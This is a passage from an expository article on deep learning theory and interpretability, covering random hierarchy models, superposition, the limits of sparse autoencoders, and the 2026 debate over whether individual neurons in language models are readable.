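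Two further tests support the explanation. In one, deep networks trained in a way that prevented them from learning new features needed exponentially many examples, even when their shape matched the hierarchy. In the other, the researchers chose the rules so that no pair was more common under one label than another. Without this correlation between small parts of the input and the label, deep networks did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

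The model greatly simplifies real data. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) lists the fixed tree and the random rules among its assumptions, and real sentences have trees of many shapes. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, they predicted that a network would need 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is encouraging, but they had to guess both assumptions and the range is wide. The mechanism also appears outside classification. According to *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), earlier studies of the same model found that networks learning to predict the next token also rebuild the hierarchy by grouping correlated strings.

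### A proof for layer-by-layer training

The m^L figure came from experiments and an approximate calculation. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) then proved that gradient descent can train an L-layer convolutional network to solve the task from m^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. Training uses only inputs and final labels, and both the network's width and the number of training steps stay polynomial.

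Training starts with the layer nearest the input, which learns to predict the label from just the first pair of letters in each example, without any of the layers above. One pair is far too little to predict the label reliably, so the layer's best output is the probability of each label given that pair. For ab, this might be the list (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The list for ca is the same, because ab and ca are synonyms. Because the layer is convolutional, the same weights can now convert all four pairs of the input into such lists.

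Those weights then stay fixed while the second layer trains. It takes the lists for the first two pairs and is again trained to predict the label, and the process repeats until the top layer receives the whole input. Before each layer's trainable weights, a fixed random transformation makes the representations of different pairs almost perpendicular, while keeping different versions of the same pair close together. This stops small errors from building up across layers. Each stage is an ordinary regression problem with a single best solution, which gradient descent can easily find. Higher layers need fewer examples because the signal is stronger there. With m = 4 and L = 3, the three stages need examples in the proportion 64 to 16 to 4.

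Ren and colleagues attribute the success of this procedure to three conditions, which they think would make it work on other tasks too:

1. The label is correlated with the low-level parts of the input, so the first layer can learn something before the layers above it have learned anything.
2. The signal that reaches a lower layer is clean, meaning that the layer does not overfit to parts of the task that belong to higher levels. Training one layer at a time could not repair such an error later.
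3. The lower-level features are at least weakly identifiable, so that a layer which fits the label well also ends up with features the next layer can use.

They present these conditions as sufficient but do not claim they are necessary, though the first resembles the requirement that Malach and colleagues found for gradient descent in general. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the main condition to check is that pairs that are not synonyms have clearly different label probabilities. Ren and colleagues showed that this very probably holds for randomly drawn rules, with a mild restriction on how often each symbol comes first.

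The theorem has important limits. It assumes that the designer knows the branching factor s, so that the network can divide the input into pairs as the rules do. Nobody can give an image network the equivalent information about photographs. It also assumes that the layers are trained one at a time, whereas engineers normally train them together. The theorem proves only the positive half of the conjecture. The claim that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples is still supported only by small experiments and informal arguments.

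*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves that depth helps with another task, learning deep quadratic functions, which apply quadratic formulas in successive levels. A network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the problem size can learn these functions efficiently, but a network of fixed depth cannot even approximate them unless its width grows faster than any polynomial.

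### Learning with intermediate labels

In the Random Hierarchy Model, the number of levels can grow only as the logarithm of the input's length, because each level multiplies the length by s. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proved a result for much deeper hierarchies, but with far more informative training data, in which every example comes with all the labels that apply to it. A photograph of a car, for example, would be labeled "car", "wheel", "window", "curved line" and so on. The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and each of the others is an easy function of simpler labels. The training procedure is not given any information about which labels are the simple ones.

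Daniely's proof uses a residual network trained one layer at a time. Each layer adds to a running sum, as in a transformer. The first layer learns to predict the simplest labels, but its predictions are too uncertain for the next level to build on. Further layers make these predictions more certain, and once they are nearly certain, the next layer can learn the labels that depend on them. The proof therefore allows many layers for each level of the hierarchy, and most of them only sharpen predictions that are already correct. This is reminiscent of the gradual refinement that researchers have measured in language models, although those models are trained quite differently.

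With this much supervision, the hierarchy can be as deep as any efficient computation. Without it, some of the same functions are probably impossible to learn, since the final label could depend on a cryptographic calculation whose intermediate steps can't be detected in the result. Daniely argues that people provide intermediate labels on a large scale, because the internet is full of descriptions at every level of detail. Daniely also proves that enough labels will form a learnable hierarchy in a simplified model of a human teacher, where each label is a majority vote among randomly chosen units of the teacher's "brain".

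This is an attractive explanation of why training on human data works so well, but Daniely concedes that its assumption about labels is extremely strong. Data sets usually give only one positive label per example, and no one has yet proved that gradient-based training of networks succeeds on these hierarchies with so few labels.

### Stand-ins for the true features

A network trained in Daniely's way represents wheels because people labelled the wheels. The network in Ren and colleagues' proof has no such guidance and learns a list of label probabilities in place of P. Ren and colleagues point out that recovering the exact rules is impossible in general without access to the hidden symbols. It is also unnecessary, because the next layer only needs synonyms to have nearly the same representation and other pairs to have clearly different ones. Many codes satisfy this, including ones that spread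 P over a large number of neurons.

Nobody expects to have a word for P, which is a symbol in an invented grammar, but the same reasoning applies to a network that learns to predict a diagnosis from scans. The theory gives some reason to expect its layers to group patterns that have the same implications for the diagnosis, but not to expect those groups to match the terms a radiologist uses. Two abnormalities that look quite different to a doctor would be synonyms for the network if they always indicated the same diagnosis, even if they called for different treatments. The wheel and window detectors in InceptionV1 are an observation about one network, and these theorems don't imply that they had to exist.

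## How a layer can hold more features than it has neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, as some neurons in InceptionV1 do to dogs and cars. In large language models, a neuron with one clear meaning seems to be the exception, so a network can't be read by listing what each neuron means. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this, and researchers have since built tools to try to separate the overlapping features in large ones.

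### Features as directions

A layer with two neurons produces two numbers, which mark a point on a plane. The layer could use one axis for wheels and the other for windows, but it could equally use two slanting directions. Suppose that each feature i has a direction wᵢ, an arrow of length 1, and a strength xᵢ. The layer's activation is then the sum

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

A neuron in the next layer can read a feature in a single step by using the feature's direction as its weights, and Elhage and colleagues think this is why networks tend to represent features as directions. Some of the evidence comes from the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if gender were a direction. A possible exception appears in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues,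 2026), which describes language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, although several overlapping one-dimensional features could produce the same picture.

Features with perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other, but a layer with n neurons has room for only n such directions. If the directions only need to be *nearly* perpendicular, the layer can hold far more, and the number grows exponentially with n. If each pair may be up to six degrees off a right angle, a standard bound guarantees at least 22,000 directions in a layer with 4,000 neurons and about 480 million in one with 8,000.

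Storing more features than neurons causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. One small overlap is harmless, but many at once can add up to a false reading, so the number of features active at the same time matters most.

### Why rare features can share space

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and a single number h to store them in. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. The next layer reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right unless both features are active, in which case they cancel, h is 0, and both appear to be absent.

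Suppose each of the two features is active with probability p, independently of the other. Both are active with probability p², and both readings are then off by 1, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always treating the other as absent gives an average squared error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. For features active in 1% of inputs, its error is fifty times smaller.

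This works only because the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Without it, even the best readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, no matter how rare the features are.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements by itself. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was 0 with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A table of weights W squeezed the list of features x into a shorter list, Wx. The same table, transposed, then expanded it again:

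x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between them. Training adjusted W and the biases b to minimize the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)² over all features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to store 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and did not store the other 15. As the features became rarer, it began to store less important ones too, at first in opposite pairs like the two in the example above. When they were very rare, it stored all 20 with overlaps. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five.

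Storing another feature in a layer removes the error from ignoring it, but adds interference with the other features. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. The rarer the features are, the more often only one is active, so interference causes less error. In small cases where the researchers could map the outcomes, the switch from ignoring a feature to storing it so that it overlaps with others was abrupt.

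"Importance" here means only importance to the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may require cleaner directions, but training provides a cleaner direction only if errors on that feature noticeably raise the loss. A rare sign on a scan may matter greatly to a few patients but hardly affect average error, and the toy model would overlap such a feature with others or drop it.

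### Five features in two dimensions

With five features, two dimensions and each feature absent 90% of the time, the toy model spread the features out like the points of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions then overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and the rest by cos 144° = −0.809. Suppose the bias is −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. The readings are:

| Active features (at strength 1) | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
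|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the reading for feature 1 is 1 − 0.309 = 0.69. The readings for its neighbours are 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the ReLU turns the negative totals for features 3 and 4 into 0. The reading for feature 1 is too low, but it identifies the right feature. When two neighbouring features are active together, the readings happen to be exactly right.

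The third row fails completely. Features 1 and 3 are active, but each reads 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes 0. Feature 2 is inactive, but it is a neighbour of both, so it reads 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.31. A better method of reading could not fix this, because the arrows for 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.62 exactly along direction 2. The layer therefore holds the same two numbers as it would if feature 2 alone were active at strength 0.62.

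If each of five features is independently active in one input out of twenty, exactly one is active in about 20% of inputs, and two or more in only about 2%. The failures all occur within that 2%, so they have little effect on average accuracy, and a validation set may contain very few of the unusual feature combinations that cause them.

The pentagon also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. If direction 1 points right, and one neuron records the horizontal position and the other the vertical, the first neuron is positive for features 1, 2 and 5 and the second for features 2 and 3. Neither neuron has a single meaning, even though every feature has a definite direction.

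### How many features can be active at once

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied when the readings identify exactly the right set of active features in a version of the toy model where each feature is either on or off. They proved that, for a layer with d dimensions and n features, well-spread directions almost always succeed on random sets of up to about d/log n active features. A guarantee for every possible set holds only up to about √d active features. Ignoring constants, a layer with 10,000 dimensions and a million features can have around 700 active features in the typical case and 100 in the worst case. As in the pentagon, a layer can perform well on typical sets and still fail completely on particular combinations.

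A layer may also hold far more features than the network could compute with the same number of neurons. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that determine which pairs of features are active together. Storing the answers for a million pairs takes about 14 dimensions, again ignoring constants, if only a few pairs are active at once. But a network of fixed depth that can be set to compute the answers for any chosen list of a million pairs needs a width of several thousand.

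### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it isn't short of space. If two features lie on perpendicular axes, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Bau and colleagues created a similar case when they made random mixtures of an image network's neurons.

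Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when a network has at least as many neurons as features, as Lecomte and colleagues found in experiments that Shi and colleagues review. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and the pressure towards sparse activations then kept those features on that neuron.

There is some indirect evidence for superposition in real language models. Roughly random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and a toy model predicts that as a model gets wider, its loss falls at the same rate. In published language models, the loss fell approximately as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. But the comparison treats every token as a feature and covers only the final table that converts the residual stream into scores. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from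 superposition, and some critics argued in 2026 that superposition is the wrong interpretation of the evidence from neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers could try to read a layer's features directly if they knew the feature directions. They don't know these directions in a trained network, so they estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

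Researchers first record the layer's activation x for each token in a large collection of text. The encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, one for each dictionary entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ is a bias. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its number, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

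Training adjusts all of these to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Every active entry adds to the penalty, so most of the fᵢ end up at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the fᵢ and lengthening the dᵢ. After training, a person or a language model labels each entry by reading the texts that activate it.

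The method assumes that the explanation with the lowest penalty is the right one. If features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are active and the dictionary already contains the five correct directions, the method can rebuild the activation exactly from entries 1 and 3, with a penalty of 2λ, or from entry 2 alone, with a penalty of 0.62λ. Minimising the loss therefore selects entry 2, even though feature 2 is not active. The assumption is reasonable only if such combinations are rare.

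### What the dictionaries found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic had released in March 2024. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token.

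Many entries had a recognizable meaning. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to neuroscience, sarcasm and errors in computer code. Some responded to the same idea in several languages, and to pictures of it, even though the autoencoders had trained only on text. Changing an entry's activation by hand could change the model's output in a way that fitted the entry's label. This is better evidence for the label than a list of texts that activate the entry.

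Templeton and colleagues also found entries for deception, bias and dangerous content, but they warn against reading too much into this, since a model can represent lies without telling any. They chose the steering examples because the steering worked, and they tuned its strength by hand. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers call the entries "features", but the main dispute is whether a given entry is a feature the model itself uses.

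### What the reconstructions leave out

The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations accounted for at least 65% of their variance, and a larger dictionary may not remove the remaining error. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 9B. It gives an unexplained share of about 31% for 16,000 entries, 22% for a million, and never less than 19%, although this limit is an extrapolation. Lower error also doesn't prove that the entries are better, because, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out, a larger dictionary makes low error easier to achieve.

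A more direct test is to replace the layer's real activations with the reconstructions and run the rest of the model. Marks and colleagues traced the computation behind subject-verb agreement in small language models through dictionary entries, treating the reconstruction errors as extra components. When they removed the errors from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed, so it depended on a part that nobody could interpret. Errors also matter in the relative of the sparse autoencoder that Ameisen and colleagues built to substitute for an 18-layer model. By their measure, about 39% of the influence from input to output runs through them.

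Part of the damage comes from training on the wrong target. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what affects the output. Braun and colleagues found a case where the autoencoder's dictionary had 593 entries close to a single direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token. They then trained dictionaries to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations. The new dictionary had two entries close to that direction, and it raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary dictionary of equal sparsity did. However, a dictionary that preserves the output may not preserve the steps the model used to compute it.

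### Good scores with the wrong entries

Researchers can check the entries directly only when they know the true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known directions. Three of the four autoencoder designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. According to Shi and colleagues, almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a rare but dangerous feature.

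The same paper also reports an experiment with autoencoders trained on real language models, with some of their directions held at or near random starting values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a label predicts when an entry will be active. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions. Other tests do distinguish the two. For example, random directions did much worse when researchers tried to control a model's output by editing a few entries.

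The sparsity penalty also causes an error called absorption. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "the word *short*". If each has its own entry, with a direction of length 1 and an activation of 1, the penalty when the word "short" appears is 2λ. If the "short" entry covers both directions, it can rebuild the activation alone, with a penalty of only √2λ, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors making the "starts with S" entry inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B, where an entry that detected words starting with S quite well was inactive on "short". The texts that activate the entry all fit its label, so someone who checked only those texts before using the entry as an alarm would not find the gap.

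Extra entries can be misleading too. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two features and found that a random dictionary of 1,000 entries achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. When a larger dictionary splits one entry into several narrower ones, the split may reflect finer distinctions in the model, or it may result only from how the loss works.

### Practical tasks

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders against linear probes on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the detector had not trained on. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The probes did better and needed few resources to make, and the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders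 a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested dictionaries under four conditions that ought to favour them: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and data that changed between training and testing. The dictionaries beat simpler methods on some individual datasets but did worse on average under all four conditions. Combining the two brought no consistent gain either. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers admit that promising results misled them at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they compared against a strong simple method.

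The best evidence for the dictionaries is an experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a classifier to tell two professions apart using biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read the 67 dictionary entries that most influenced the classifier and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group the classifier handled worst rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random entries changed nothing. However, the person knew the task and could recognize gender as the problem. Deleting gendered words also works well.

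A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept people have already thought of, while a dictionary can suggest a shortcut nobody suspected, which would be much more valuable in a hospital or a bank. The comparisons with probes all used concepts the researchers had named beforehand, so they do not measure this benefit.

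## Whether single neurons can be read

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed unreadable. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which, if correct, left little point in studying such neurons one by one. As Nick Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a network that has run out of neurons could combine unrelated features in many almost equally good ways, so which features share a neuron would reveal almost nothing about how the network works.

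Two projects in 2023 suggested that neurons in language models were no easier to read. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. An OpenAI project to explain neurons automatically found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

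Cammarata started the OpenAI project and had earlier helped establish the case for superposition in image networks. In October 2026, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, he argued that he and most of the field had misread the evidence.

### Cats, cars and a V shape

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. This gives the neuron a single meaning, although a less informative one than "cat" or "car". Later layers would still need other evidence, such as fur or wheels, to tell a cat from a car.

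Cammarata also rejects the example of superposition in *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote. In that example, InceptionV1 seemed to store cars on dog neurons for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

He then retrained InceptionV1 with the same model size and training data, but with design changes that engineers have since developed to help deeper layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99–100% were in the retrained network. The retrained network had no more neurons than the original, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the main problem.

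Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have had more neurons with unrelated meanings. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

This is good evidence about InceptionV1, though "easily interpretable" is a looser standard than Bau and colleagues' pixel counts. The result may not hold for every image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an older network, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The neurons gave less complete explanations, and people found them harder to understand. AlexNet has none of the newer design changes, so the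 two results are compatible, but anyone who wants to read a network's neurons has to check that particular network.

Cammarata explains most of the neurons that still look polysemantic as cases of what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

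### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In this and most other recent language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor works as a gate, so when it is near zero, the neuron's activation is too. When the gate is open, the second factor determines whether the activation is positive or negative. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them the neuron's poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related functions, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood.

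Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately raises the share found to have a single meaning. A neuron that means one thing when it is positive and something unrelated when it is negative is polysemantic by the older standard, but each of its poles has only one meaning.

The result also depends on the threshold above which an activation counts. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period, so it has a single function only if the threshold excludes the weak responses. Cammarata says that for strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the small samples he has examined closely are not arbitrary mixtures. The result can also depend on the software used. In this case it analysed only the preceding text, so it missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next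 word was "boat".

It is also unclear what counts as "one thing." The "diy" neuron represents one thing if a chain of associations is enough to connect what it responds to, and two or three things if it isn't. This is a weakness because, with enough effort, people can find a chain of associations between almost any two ideas. Cammarata's answer is to watch neurons acquire their meanings during training, which is a much better check than thinking of a connection afterwards.

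He advises readers to treat the 90% as a broad indication. That figure and the 1.7% from 2023 come from different models, tools and standards, so comparing them does not show that neurons have become fifty times more readable. A fairer test is whether a description of a neuron lets someone predict what the neuron will do.

### Predicting when a neuron will fire

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran tests of this kind on another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In this "mixture of experts" model, each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few groups for each token. One further group, the shared expert, is always on.

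They first tested how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This partly justifies a high threshold, since activations that hardly affect the model's predictions may not need an explanation.

To see what each neuron does within the network, Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later ones used its output. They then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more effect than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode.

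AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated values, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. New text written from the descriptions could activate the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

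The last result is hard to explain unless the descriptions are largely right. The 95% is less impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. "Names of American states" would score well as a description of a neuron that responds only to Colorado, since most random text mentions no state. A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, the judge will flag about 50 passages wrongly for each one it flags correctly.

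Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found neurons usable before Goodfire did. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that representing a model's computation took no more active neurons than active entries in a sparse autoencoder. They used this result to trace the causes of a model's outputs through its own neurons, without training a substitute.

But the measurements of weak activations by Tigges and colleagues all come from one model, and they left its shared expert untouched. The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that with the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. (A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12% for the same rise in loss.) The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise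 in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, those without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons, however, went up:

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
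| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For following a model's reasoning, the number of neurons that take part in each prediction matters more than the share that do. A larger model may have neurons that are easier to interpret individually and still be harder to understand, because each prediction involves more of them.

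### What a neuron adds to the stream

The studies from 2023 mostly described neurons by the texts that activated them. A neuron also has fixed output weights. When it fires, it multiplies these weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens, the method that turns patterns in the stream into words, to find out what neurons contribute to the stream. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, was written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

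One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automatic description of when it activates did not mention John. Some of the neurons that earlier raters gave up on may also have had a clear effect but a confusing set of causes.

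Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, much less often than the superposition account would suggest. But the J-lens could miss a second contribution that doesn't correspond to a word. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers.

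Shone and Dunlap's third finding is that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron holds the fact. The neurons involved generally represented related concepts. Their conclusion seems right, although readers get a long list of partial contributions rather than a single reason.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also found practical uses for neurons. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Results for sparse autoencoders are similar, but neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

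Researchers have also used neurons to check attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined published models that other researchers had trained to do worse on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and neurons helped to show how. Someone who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

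### Superposition in the stream

Readable neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere in a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer working near full capacity compresses features in its residual stream but not in its neurons, which are in the part of each layer called the MLP. The stream needs more compression because it carries what every layer adds to it, while each layer has its own neurons, usually several times as many as the stream has dimensions.

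Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh what a network gained. These arguments rest on plausibility, but one piece of evidence also supports them. Goodfire's method for splitting a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

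The toy model of superposition can be right about how networks store features even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one job. The toy model applies no ReLU to its compressed list, so the list resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons.

Transformer neurons affect each other through the residual stream, where superposition makes many directions overlap, rather than through direct connections like those between InceptionV1's wheel and car neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson point out that even perfectly readable units would interfere with each other there. Two units that are never active together on real text can have a large calculated weight between them, which looks like part of a mechanism but may do nothing useful, so someone who knew what every neuron meant could still be misled about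 how they work together. The paper also still describes the neurons themselves as polysemantic.

### From neurons to a decision

Several researchers thought Cammarata's essay promised too much, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

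Potts's first complaint was reasonable in October, but it is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have published their tests. Hilton's percentage can't be checked, because there is no agreed way to measure what share of a model people understand. But the point behind it still holds after the November results, because those results are mainly about individual neurons, and a decision depends on a great many neurons together.

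If a lender used the largest Gemma 3 model to assess a loan application and refused it, a list of the neurons involved would not explain the refusal, even if each neuron's description were perfectly clear. By inneratom-ai's measure, the model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token. Reading their descriptions at one per second would take 79 hours for a single token, and a 500-token application would involve 143 million activations. The descriptions would also leave out what the attention part of each layer had done. Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires compression, and their argument applies to readable neurons as much as to unreadable weights.

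This calculation is somewhat unfair to the neuron researchers, because the model needs the 286,000 neurons to keep its predictions nearly intact on text in general, and many of them may have nothing to do with the refusal. Tracing methods like the one Arora and colleagues built are meant to find the neurons that caused a particular output. If a few dozen neurons accounted for most of the decision, and switching them off reversed it, the lender would have something close to a reason. This approach has worked for short prompts with one-word answers. But a loan decision may depend on small contributions from thousands of neurons, as recalling facts seems to on a smaller scale, in which case any short list would leave out most of the cause.

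Cammarata makes a good case that researchers gave up on neurons too early, but he concedes that his findings are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The claim that people can now understand why a model made a particular decision is much stronger, and none of the studies has shown this for a decision of any complexity.

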